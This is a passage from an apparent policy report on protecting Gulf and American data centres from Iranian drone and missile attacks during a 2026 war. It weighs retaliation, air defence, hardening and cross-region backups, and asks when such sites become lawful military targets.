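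The convoys kept sailing and most of the reflagged tankers came through unharmed, so this is probably the best precedent for Harding. The United States chose targets related to the attacks and did not invade Iran or try to overthrow its government. American warships also escorted the tankers, so no one can tell how much the threat of retaliation achieved on its own. Iran kept attacking neutral ships that had no escort. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. An air-defence battery could protect a data centre as the warships protected the tankers, with some of the same risk of mistakes.

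#### Saudi oil, 2019

On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles struck the oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and briefly cut the kingdom's output by about half. The Houthis claimed the attack, the United States blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded", but he responded with economic sanctions and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia. Two days after the attack, he said it had been on Saudi Arabia, not the United States.

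Harding's declaration would remove that distinction for American companies' assets, but not the other reasons for restraint in 2019, when retaliation could have started a war with Iran and the attacker's identity was in dispute. Gulf governments remembered the episode, and a Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi in January 2022, as signs that American protection was unreliable.

#### The Red Sea since 2023

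The United States threatened retaliation and then carried it out, but this did not stop Houthi attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis began the attacks in November 2023, citing the war in Gaza. In early January 2024 the United States and about a dozen partners warned them of consequences, and American and British air strikes began little more than a week later. The Houthis had survived years of Saudi bombing, so more bombing did them little further harm, and defying the United States brought them prestige.

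A heavier American bombing campaign from March to May 2025 ended with an Omani-brokered agreement that the Houthis would stop attacking American ships. In July they sank two merchant ships that were not American. Likewise, an American threat to retaliate only for attacks on American data centres might leave nearby Bahraini or European ones no safer.

A threat to the attacker also does little to reassure customers. London insurers listed the southern Red Sea as a danger area in December 2023, and within weeks container traffic through the Suez Canal had fallen by about 67%, according to The Maritime Executive's *The Insurance Chokepoint*. Shipowners were reacting to the chance of an attack, and air strikes on Yemen did not bring most of them back.

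#### The American guarantee to Qatar

The order on Qatar is the closest recent test of a declaration like Harding's, because it named critical infrastructure and the war came five months later. Trump signed it after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* called the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country and expected it to deter Israel. RANE's *Trump's Security Guarantees for Qatar Unlikely to Offer Enough Reassurance* (2025) also expected it to deter Israel in the short term, but thought it unlikely to deter Iran.

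RANE was right about Iran. Qatar detected 65 ballistic missiles and 12 drones in the opening attacks and shot down all but two missiles and one drone, according to *Ministries of Defense, Interior, Foreign Affairs* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both missiles reached Al Udeid, a base that American forces use, so Iran could say it was attacking the United States and not Qatar. Iran could not make that claim when its missiles hit the gas plants at Ras Laffan on 18 March, after Israel struck South Pars.

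Trump then threatened in a social media post to "massively blow up the entirety" of South Pars if Iran hit Qatar's gas plants again. He also promised that Israel would not attack the field as long as Iran spared Qatar. This was a much better threat than the order because Trump specified the act he would punish, the penalty and the reward for restraint. QatarEnergy reported a new attack on Ras Laffan soon afterwards, according to Argus Media's *Trump threatens South Pars as Qatar LNG plant hit again* (2026). The reports came so close together that Iran may have launched the missiles before anyone in Tehran had read the post.

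In the following weeks the United States issued an ultimatum over the strait and then entered talks, and it did not destroy the gas field. Attacks on Qatar continued. On 1 April a cruise missile hit a tanker leased to QatarEnergy, according to The Peninsula (2026). Qatar told the UN Security Council that it had intercepted seven more ballistic missiles and several drones on 8 April (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar Sends 14th Identical Letter to UN Security Council*, 2026).

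The order may have worked on Israel, which is not known to have attacked Qatar again. Israel depends on American weapons and diplomatic support, so Washington could punish it without using force. Iran had little left to lose by angering the United States. Iran attacked Oman less than any other Gulf state. Oman had no such American guarantee but kept close diplomatic channels with Tehran, though it also matters less to American forces in the region. Within three weeks of the war's start, Quilliam and Alexander (2026) concluded in *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson* that Gulf governments should stop relying on American guarantees.

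### What Washington said about the threats to technology companies

On 31 March 2026 the Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. It called American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). It said the companies should expect their facilities to be destroyed from 8 p.m. the next day for every further assassination in Iran, and advised their employees to leave work at once.

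In the American reply, an unnamed White House official told Reuters that the military was ready to "curtail any attacks by Iran" and pointed to a 90% drop in Iranian missile and drone attacks, according to Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026). The official was claiming denial, meaning that American forces would stop the missiles, and didn't threaten any punishment for hitting a company. The State Department warned of possible attacks, and the embassy in Saudi Arabia told Americans to take shelter and keep away from windows.

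By 2 April an Iranian attack had reportedly damaged Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. ACLED's figures partly support the official, because Iran's daily attacks on the Gulf fell sharply between the first and fifth weeks of the war. The attacks increased again just before the ceasefire of 8 April, and a data centre in Bahrain was among the targets. The United States is not publicly known to have launched a strike specifically in response to an attack on a data centre, either then or in July.

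Iran has since made the threat more explicit. In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centres, AI facilities and cables in the region if intense fighting resumed. On 30 November he told CNN that Iran would attack such sites if the White House ordered new strikes, adding that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Iran has acted on threats like this before. In late June it attacked Bahrain and Kuwait in response to new American air strikes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Iran attacks Bahrain and Kuwait following U.S. strikes*).

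As of early December 2026, Washington had not publicly promised to retaliate for an attack on a data centre and had not adopted Harding's declaration. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes little coordination among the defence, diplomatic and development aid parts of the American response. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a committee that will consider risks to AI infrastructure, among other things, and report by January 2027.

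Rezaei's threat would be especially hard to deter with a counter-threat, because Iran says it will hit data centres after American bombs fall, when it will already be suffering most of what Washington could threaten. The United States could prevent that attack by not ordering the strikes, but Iran would then learn that threatening American companies works. If the United States does strike, its best chance of protecting the data centres is to spare something Iran values, announce this beforehand, and keep sparing it for as long as Iran leaves the data centres alone.

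### Saboteurs and deniable proxies

To retaliate, a government must know who attacked. If the United States had a 40% chance of identifying who sent a drone, and would then retaliate half the time, the attacker would face a 20% chance of retaliation. With the peacetime numbers, the attacker's expected harm falls from 10 to 4, which is no longer enough to deter an attack that the same threat would have deterred if it had been made openly. Governments also need evidence they can show to allies, and the best evidence may come from sources they cannot reveal.

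Retaliation may not deter attackers even when their identity is known. In Iraq, for example, pro-Iranian militias carried out more than 80 drone and shelling attacks in March 2026, and hit American-linked facilities in over 20 of them. The United States responded with around 100 air strikes on militias that formally belong to Iraq's armed forces but largely run themselves. The attacks continued into April, and the strikes put the Iraqi government, which could not control the militias, in a difficult position. A militia with few fixed assets has less to lose than a state, and its sponsor loses nothing when the strikes hit another country.

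The United States could instead threaten the sponsor by announcing that it will hold Iran responsible for any attack by a group that Iran arms. It would then need to prove only that Iran armed the group, not that Iran ordered the attack. But a militia that wanted a war between the United States and Iran could start one by hitting a data centre, and so could anyone else who got hold of an Iranian drone. A promise of automatic retaliation would be dangerous in a case like the Nord Stream sabotage, which had several plausible culprits.

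Lone saboteurs are harder still to deter with military threats because they have no territory to bomb. Some, like Seth Pendley, who plotted to blow up a data centre in Virginia, want to provoke a violent reaction, so threatening decisive force would make their plots more attractive to them. The prospect of arrest may deter such people if they think it likely enough, but it did not deter Pendley.

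## Making attacks less worthwhile through defence and redundancy

In the attacker's comparison, *s* × *G* > *r* × *H*, a threat to retaliate raises the expected harm on the right. Deterrence by denial reduces the left side by lowering the chance of success (*s*) or the gain from it (*G*). Denial doesn't require the defender to know who the attacker is, or to convince anyone that it would go to war over a data centre.

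The wartime attacker in the earlier example attacked because its expected gain of 6 units (60% of 10) exceeded the added harm of 2.5 it expected. A defence that cut the chance of success to 20% would deter it by lowering the expected gain to 2. Backups that cut the gain from success to 4 would also deter it, since 60% of 4 is 2.4. Combining a smaller cut in the chance of success, to 40%, with a smaller cut in the gain, to 6, would also lower the expected gain to 2.4.

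The comparison leaves out what the attacker could achieve by using the weapons elsewhere. Even an attacker that fears no retaliation has reason to spare a data centre if the same drones would achieve more against a refinery, though the refinery would then be attacked instead.

Active defence means shooting down or disabling incoming weapons, and hardening means making a building more difficult to damage. Both mainly reduce an attack's chance of success. Redundancy means running or copying services elsewhere, which reduces what an attacker gains from a successful attack.

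### What air defence can do for one building

The UAE's air defences performed very well in March 2026, but drones still hit two Amazon sites. From 1 to 8 March the country detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, over half of all those recorded in the Gulf, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Middle East Eye put the UAE's interception rate in the opening days above 92%, which Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called "extraordinary".

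A high interception rate protects a single building less than it seems to, because the attacker can send more drones. The table gives the chance that at least one drone gets through, assuming the defence has the same chance of stopping each one. Ukrainian operators claim the 97% rate for their interceptor drones, according to ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the Missile Math*.

| Drones sent at one site | Defence stops 92% | Defence stops 97% |
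|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 14% |
| 10 | 57% | 26% |
| 20 | 81% | 46% |

If one hit counts as success, deterring the wartime attacker requires keeping the chance of a hit below 25%. A defence that stops 97% of drones would achieve that against nine drones but not against ten. Grieco put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, so adding a tenth is cheap. The defender's real odds could be worse, because Iran launched drones in large waves to overwhelm the defences, or better, because one drone may do little damage.

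Missiles are an expensive way to stop drones. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much as a Shahed. Grieco estimated that the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones, according to Semafor's *Mohammed’s view*. CSIS thinks forcing this spending was part of Iran's purpose. So even when air defence lowers the attacker's chance of destroying a building, the attacker can still gain by making the defender spend heavily.

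Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000 each. Ukrainian officials put their success rate above 60%, while operators claim 97%. At 60%, three interceptors sent at one Shahed would bring it down about 94% of the time, if each one's chance of success is independent of the others', and would cost at most $12,000. Ukraine signed ten-year drone agreements with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar in April 2026. The Washington Institute attributes Gulf states' interest partly to the rising price of American systems and the strain on American factories, and partly to Washington's changeable foreign policy.

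In the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, US Army air defence officer Peter Mitchell argues that an interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents, not the price of the target it hits. By that standard, a $4 million missile protecting a $1 billion data centre is worth its price if it cuts the chance of total loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the drone would do only $50 million of damage, the missile must cut the chance of a hit by more than 8 percentage points, which it would usually still do.

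The shortage of interceptor missiles is a bigger problem than their price. Mitchell and CSIS agree that cheap weapons should be used against drones so that Patriots are saved for ballistic missiles, which no cheap weapon can stop. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reported an estimate that rebuilding American stocks would take several years, although Lockheed Martin had just won a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to make more. A commander short of interceptors will protect air bases and cities before data centres. Interceptor drones would not fill the whole gap, since Iran said it used cruise missiles against Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain in July.

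### Who may shoot down a drone

#### The United States

The owner of an American data centre is generally not allowed to disable a drone. Federal law forbids destroying or seizing aircraft, including drones, and jamming or taking over a drone's radio link can break communications and computer-crime laws. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from these laws for certain protective work. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act gave similar powers to state and local police, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

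Under the federal rule of July 2026 that put the Act into effect, officers can qualify online to detect and track drones. To disable drones, they must attend a two-week course at an FBI centre in Alabama, which had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. Private contractors cannot qualify.

Police must normally give 30 days' notice of an operation to disable drones, according to *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Critical infrastructure sites can have a standing operations plan that lasts up to a year. A police force near the data centres of northern Virginia could therefore plan for lasting protection if it could get enough officers onto the training course.

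Owners may use cameras, radar and acoustic sensors to detect drones. But the rule leaves it unclear whether they may use sensors that pick up a drone's radio signals, according to Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed that owners who want a flight ban over their site must be able to receive the identification signals that drones broadcast, although people who fly drones with hostile intent are the least likely to broadcast them. The Chamber lobbies for business, but its complaint seems fair, because one part of the government may discourage equipment that another part wants owners to have.

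U.S. Senator Tom Cotton's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* would let trained staff and contractors disable drones at sites the government designates as high-risk. It would authorise $250 million in grants and protect companies from lawsuits except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The designated sites would have to include nuclear power stations and key parts of the electricity grid, but the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether to include data centres. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. The SAFER SKIES Act also calls for a report to Congress, due in December 2026, on extending the power to disable drones to infrastructure owners if the police cannot fully protect them, according to *Airport Alert*, a notice from the airport executives' association AAAE.

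These powers are meant for drones that a criminal or saboteur might fly over a fence. The armed forces are responsible for defending American territory against another country's missiles and military drones.

#### The Gulf and Ukraine

Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (26) of 2022* (2022), anyone who unlawfully seizes a drone, or hacks into one to commit a crime, faces six months to five years in prison, a fine, or both. Dubai's law also counts illegal seizure and control as unlawful interference with aviation, according to Dubai Media's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law regulating drone activity in Dubai*. The federal decree does not apply to drones that the security forces operate. It covers only drones in civil use, so an Iranian Shahed may fall outside it, but it gives private owners no right to shoot one down. A company that wanted to fly its own interceptors would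 need permits.

Governments have good reason to keep air defence under military control. CSIS notes that in the first week of the war, Kuwait's air defences mistook three American F-15E jets for enemy aircraft and shot them down. Separate company crews firing on their own judgement near a busy airport could make worse mistakes.

Ukraine lets companies take part in air defence under air force command. Approved companies form armed crews to protect their own sites, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Private air defense is now operational*. By August 2026, 51 companies had joined, up from 13 in March, but only four had crews on duty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's private air defense has quadrupled since spring*. Those crews had shot down more than 50 drones, including a fast jet-powered model. Russia launches hundreds of drones on its heaviest nights, so the crews add little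 to national defence, though they are probably valuable to the sites they protect.

A Gulf government could set up a similar scheme and ask hyperscale operators to fund crews. The crews would then be fighting Iran, which most companies would not ask their security guards to do.

### Strengthening the building

Most security at data centres is designed to stop intruders and car bombs. Jones describes blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry and vehicle barriers, and quotes a security consultant who said that missiles had "not been the top priority". Stronger walls could still help with a near miss, though less with a direct hit by a large missile. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a defence research institute in London, attributes the damage in Bahrain on 1 March to debris from a nearby strike.

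The most thorough form of hardening is to build underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September that the UAE was considering this. *When the Cloud Meets the Ground*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TRENDS Research & Advisory, already describes a shift from glass-and-steel campuses to "digital bunkers". That may be premature, since Jones found in March that few companies were building underground.

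Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, told Jones that a nuclear-hardened underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. A shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, so going underground would add about $100 million. If the finished site is worth $1 billion, the extra cost is justified when building underground lowers the chance of total loss over the building's life by more than 10 percentage points. An owner in Bahrain might well expect a reduction that large, but an owner in Ireland probably would not. Hall sells bunkers, so he may be understating the extra cost.

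Building underground would also take longer. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years, compared with 18 months to three years above ground, and it would be harder to maintain and expand. Owners can't move existing sites underground, so they can only reinforce them.

A bunker protects machines and data better than it keeps customers online, because the computers inside still depend on outside services. Attackers can also see which sites are underground, so some attacks may move to less protected ones.

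### Why nearby zones can fail together

Availability zones protect well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Fires and power cuts seldom spread across tens of kilometres, so it is reasonable to treat these failures as independent.

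A military campaign that can reach all three zones removes that protection. If there is a 2% chance each year of a war in which an enemy disables every zone in the region, the chance of losing the region is about 2%, which is 20,000 times the risk from accidents alone. A fourth zone nearby would cut the risk from accidents to one in 100 million but leave the risk from war at 2%. If the customer added a copy in a distant region that the enemy cannot reach, and that copy had a 0.1% chance of failing in the same year for other reasons, the chance of losing both would be one in 50,000.

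Zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, a short distance for weapons that can cross the Gulf. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that the losses in Bahrain showed the limits of this separation. Separate zones still helped somewhat in the UAE, where a customer with a second copy outside mec1-az2 lost its service but may yet recover its records.

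Operators accept this risk to keep their systems fast. A payments system that waits for a neighbouring zone to confirm each transaction loses only about a millisecond. Confirmation from a region 5,000 kilometres away would take at least 50 milliseconds, and some transactions need several confirmations in a row. Many distant copies therefore run slightly behind the original. The table shows the usual choices.

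| What the customer keeps in a distant region | If the home region is lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Daily backup | Service may take days to rebuild; up to a day of records is lost | Storage and data transfer |
| Small standby system with a continuous copy | Service can return within hours; the last seconds or minutes of records are lost | Storage and a little computing |
| Full duplicate that already serves customers | Little or no interruption | Roughly twice the normal bill |

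### What keeps customers from copying data abroad

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that storing copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. Customers often keep the copy in the same region because the transfer costs less. If a company would lose $5 million without its records, paying $24,000 a year to keep a copy abroad is worthwhile when the annual chance of losing the originals is above about 0.5%. For the same loss, a full duplicate system costing $1 million a year would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 20%. Before the war, a Gulf retailer could therefore reasonably have gone without a duplicate system, but having no distant copy was much riskier.

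Backups also need computers to run on. When a region fails, all its customers look for spare capacity at once, and the American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. A customer can reserve capacity in advance, but then it pays for machines that mostly stand idle.

Data residency laws can be another obstacle to keeping copies abroad. They require certain records, often about health, banking or government, to stay in the country so that local courts and regulators can reach them and foreign ones can't easily. A law that requires only one copy at home still allows another abroad, but one that forbids export, like the Emirati rule on patients' records, confines every copy to the country unless an exception applies. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 kilometres long, so a strict export ban there would keep every copy within reach of the same attack.

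Governments can permit copies abroad without giving up much control. A regulator could let a hospital store encrypted records in Europe and keep the key itself, as long as the only key isn't in the data centre at risk of attack. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where the servers have legal protection similar to an embassy's. Gulf governments should not wait as long as Ukraine did to change the law, because an attack may destroy the servers before their data can be copied.

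### Large AI training clusters

Customer-facing cloud services, such as a bank's payments system or a shop's website, can move fairly easily because they run on standard servers that exist in every region. A training cluster is much harder to replace because it consists of thousands of specialised chips, joined by very fast connections, that work together for weeks or months to produce one AI model.

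Training progress is easy to protect. Developers regularly save the model's state so that they can resume after a fault. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a saved state might take up 16 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to copy to another continent at 100 gigabits a second. A developer that made such a copy every few hours would lose only a few hours of training in an attack.

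The developer would then need another cluster of similar size, and almost nobody keeps one idle. The American Security Project reports that 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly because of constraints on power supply. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* finds that waiting times for some large electrical equipment have risen from under a year to more than four. At the earlier figure of $12 million per megawatt, the buildings for a spare one-gigawatt cluster would cost $12 billion, not including chips.

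Redundancy lowers the gain from attacking a bank's cloud service much more than from attacking a training cluster. AI services that answer users' questions fall in between, because they can move to another region if it has enough spare chips. For a training cluster, location matters most, followed by air defence and hardening. But stopping a training run would attract little immediate public attention, unlike a failure of card payments.

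An attacker may also gain by frightening investors, and keeping copies of data cannot prevent this. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that the March strikes aimed to create hesitation about the UAE's AI projects and had failed. By September, it was less clear that they had failed. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The war may be only one reason for the delay.

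### Who should pay

A company cannot reasonably be expected to defend itself against a state's armed forces. In most places it is illegal to try, and companies cannot get military radar or the scarce missiles that stop ballistic weapons. Air defence also protects everyone in the area, so a company that bought a missile battery would be paying to protect its neighbours too. The host government should therefore provide air defence, and could recover part of the cost through a charge on large commercial sites.

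Gulf states already defend their oil infrastructure. Abu Dhabi's state security force for energy infrastructure became part of the UAE's National Guard (Binnie, 2023, *IDEX 2023*). Jesse Marks, quoted by Jones, sees no reason why data centres should be harder to defend than refineries, and asks whether governments will include them in the same defences or treat them as ordinary commercial property. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants Washington to protect designated data centres in the US as it protects strategic ports and air bases. The list of designated sites should be short, because each added site spreads the same defences more thinly. An operator that builds within range of an enemy to save on power or taxes shouldn't automatically get a place on it.

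The cost of protecting data centres depends heavily on the attacker. The American Security Project says that American AI data centres need at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030. That could pay for a great deal of fencing, screening and monitoring, so the figure makes sense for defending against saboteurs and hackers. It would be far too low for a war with a state, since it would buy 500 Patriot missiles but no launchers to fire them.

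Owners should normally pay for hardening, because it mainly protects their own buildings and machines. If a government wants a stronger building than the owner would choose, perhaps because its emergency services depend on the site, the government should pay the extra cost.

Operators and customers should share the cost of redundancy. Operators decide how much spare capacity to keep in other regions, and they can charge for reserving it. Customers know which records they most need to keep, so the larger ones should pay for their own copies. Small businesses are the most likely to have no copy. An operator could include a distant backup in their price by default and let them decline it, but where data residency laws forbid moving data abroad, the government would have to change the law first.

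## When an attack on a data centre may be lawful or stabilising

The law of armed conflict allows a country at war to destroy an enemy data centre that does military work. One strategy for advanced AI rests on the claim that the world is safer if the great powers' largest AI projects stay open to sabotage.

Governments may still defend a data centre that is a lawful target, just as they deter attacks on air bases, which are also lawful targets. But if an enemy lawfully attacked a data centre, the United States would struggle to justify responding with the "decisive force" that Harding recommends. The law also limits what the United States may bomb in return.

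### The test for a military objective

In war, an armed force may attack only military objectives, and every other object is civilian. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, explains that Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty, but customary law binds them to the same definition.

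Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends partly on its present use and its purpose, meaning the use the enemy intends for it. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, its contribution to military action can be small. A power station that supplies a command post qualifies even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. But an attacker that relies on future use needs reliable evidence of the enemy's plans. The advantage gained from the attack must also be military, so hurting the economy or pushing a government to negotiate does not count. A building becomes civilian again once its military use has permanently ended.

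Attacking a military objective can still be illegal. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, for example by striking at night, when fewer people are at work. These rules bind both sides, whoever started the war.

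### Three data centres

Klonowska and Schmitt judge a data centre by what the particular building does rather than who owns it. By that test, attacking one that serves only shops, hospitals and banks is unlawful, even if its owner has a contract with the Pentagon. Some government work doesn't make a data centre a lawful target either, such as storing staff records for civilian park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

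If 5% of the servers in the building process intelligence for an air force, the dominant view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. If those servers were in a separate building on the same campus, only that building would become one.

Lawyers disagree about whether to count the damage to the other 95% of the servers. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as a single target, so they do not count the civilian machines inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks those machines do count. On either view, the attacker must consider people in the building, neighbouring property and any foreseeable physical harm from the outage, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its patients' records. Mere inconvenience does not count. Lawyers have not settled whether data is an "object", so the permanent loss of customers' records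 in Bahrain might not count either.

Military backups make an attack on a data centre harder to justify as proportionate, while civilian backups make it easier. If an air force that uses the data centre has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying the site gains the attacker little, so the civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. If hospitals that use it have copies elsewhere, the expected civilian harm falls. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that backups should not affect whether destroying the site offers a definite military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt agree, but would consider backups when weighing that advantage against civilian harm.

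In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) give shared sites more protection. They think bombing one may be indiscriminate, since a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They draw on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, which they read as forbidding a cyberattack on a whole shared data centre when a more precise one is possible. That reasoning is persuasive if the attacker could have hacked the air force's servers instead. If it could not, the dominant view would allow the bombing as long as the civilian harm was not excessive.

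In a third case, the attacker suspects military use but cannot verify it. The attacker must then presume that the building is civilian, a presumption also found in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. No rule specifies how certain an attacker must be. Klonowska and Schmitt would consider the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong, so an attacker would need more certainty about a site that supports hospitals than about an isolated warehouse.

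It is hard to be certain from outside a cloud data centre who is using it and for what, and sometimes it is hard from inside too. The Intercept (2026) reports that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud. Secrecy protects the military customer if an attacker obeys the presumption, but otherwise the civilian customers share the danger without knowing why.

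### Iran's reasons for striking Amazon

Iran's stated reason for the March strikes counts against Iran if taken literally. Its Fars news agency, as quoted in *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, said the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. An attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. "Identify" may be a poor translation, since The Intercept's version has "highlight". But drawing attention to an enemy's dependence on Amazon brings a political rather than a military advantage.

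Iranian state media also argued, more specifically, that the sites were legitimate targets because the US military used AI hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* supports the general claim, reporting that the military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS and that Claude was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

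Nobody has publicly shown that any of this work ran in the UAE or Bahrain. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if American forces used the Gulf sites, they were more likely to have run AI tools there than stored data, because nearby computers respond faster. Another country's armed forces could also have been customers.

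Moffet and Travers conclude that the strikes were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt consider them unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use, but think there is too little public information for a final judgement. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a centre supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is a lawful target. That supports Iran's case only if these centres did so. The strikes were probably unlawful on the public evidence. Iran had strong reason to publish any proof of military use, and if it had none, the centres are presumed civilian.

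The July strikes in Bahrain are even harder to defend, because the AWS region there was already offline and doing no military work. To justify them, Iran would have needed reliable evidence that an enemy planned to use the equipment after repairs, or that another tenant at the struck sites was doing military work.

#### Retaliation against civilian sites

The Revolutionary Guard's threat to destroy American companies' facilities for every further assassination sounds like a reprisal, which in law is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects. For countries outside the treaty, customary law may allow them, but only as a last resort, after a warning, and if they are proportionate and approved at a very senior level. A country may direct reprisals only at the state responsible for the violations, so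 attacking a data centre in Bahrain would be legally doubtful even if an American company owned it.

The same limits apply to American threats. In July President Trump threatened to bomb one Iranian bridge or power station each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* concludes that this would be unlawful unless each one was a military objective. Likewise, if the United States threatened Iran's power stations to protect data centres, it could lawfully bomb only those that serve Iran's military. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) argues that some do, because they supply areas from which Iranian forces launch drones and missiles.

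### Objects that sustain a war effort

The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most countries. Under the Pentagon's manual, as Lawfare quotes it, an object qualifies if it contributes to the enemy's "war-fighting, war-supporting, or war-sustaining capability". The standard example of a war-sustaining object is an oil terminal whose export revenue pays for the war.

The article on Iran's electrical grid calls this view controversial but correct. Most states and legal writers reject it, because almost every productive business helps finance a country's war and nobody can be sure that a given dollar would have bought a weapon. Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* argues that American forces have been more restrained than the manual's wording suggests, and have looked for a discernible link between their targets and military action. When they bombed Iran's Kharg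 Island in 2026, they hit stores of mines and missiles and left the oil installations standing.

On the broadest reading of the law, Iran could justify an attack on a Gulf cloud region without showing that any soldier used it. Banks and payment systems run there, and they support the economies of states that fund armed forces and host American bases. The US government therefore has good reason to adopt the narrower reading publicly if it wants its companies' data centres left alone.

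### The strike on Bank Sepah

Early on 11 March 2026 a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that pays much of Iran's military. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) places it on Haghani Street. The Jerusalem Post calls it the bank's data centre, while Cyprus Mail (2026), citing an Iranian news agency, calls it an administrative building. Iran's foreign minister said it was a branch "full of employees". Both computers and staff may have been inside, and whether the strike was proportionate would depend heavily on the number of staff.

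#### Who carried it out

Israel or the United States almost certainly carried out the strike, since both were bombing Tehran at the time, but it is not publicly established which. Neither government is known to have claimed it. The Washington Times (2026) describes the strike as Israeli, while Geopolitical Monitor attributes it to both countries without citing a claim by either. Iran's military command also blamed both.

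Israel's record makes it the more likely attacker. It had designated Iran's central bank a terrorist entity, which Geopolitical Monitor saw as preparation for possible strikes on Iranian banks. In 2024 it also bombed branches of al-Qard al-Hassan, a financial institution linked to the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. This evidence is circumstantial. Even if Israel carried out the strike, Washington could not easily disown it, because the United States and Israel were fighting as allies.

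#### Whether it was lawful

The 2024 strikes raised much the same legal question. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that a bank is a civilian object, and noted that Israel had accused al-Qard al-Hassan of funding Hezbollah but not of taking part in the fighting. *Targeting Enemy Logistics* argues instead that if Hezbollah used money held at al-Qard al-Hassan to buy weapons and pay fighters, as Israel said, then attacking those holdings would be like attacking a military treasury.

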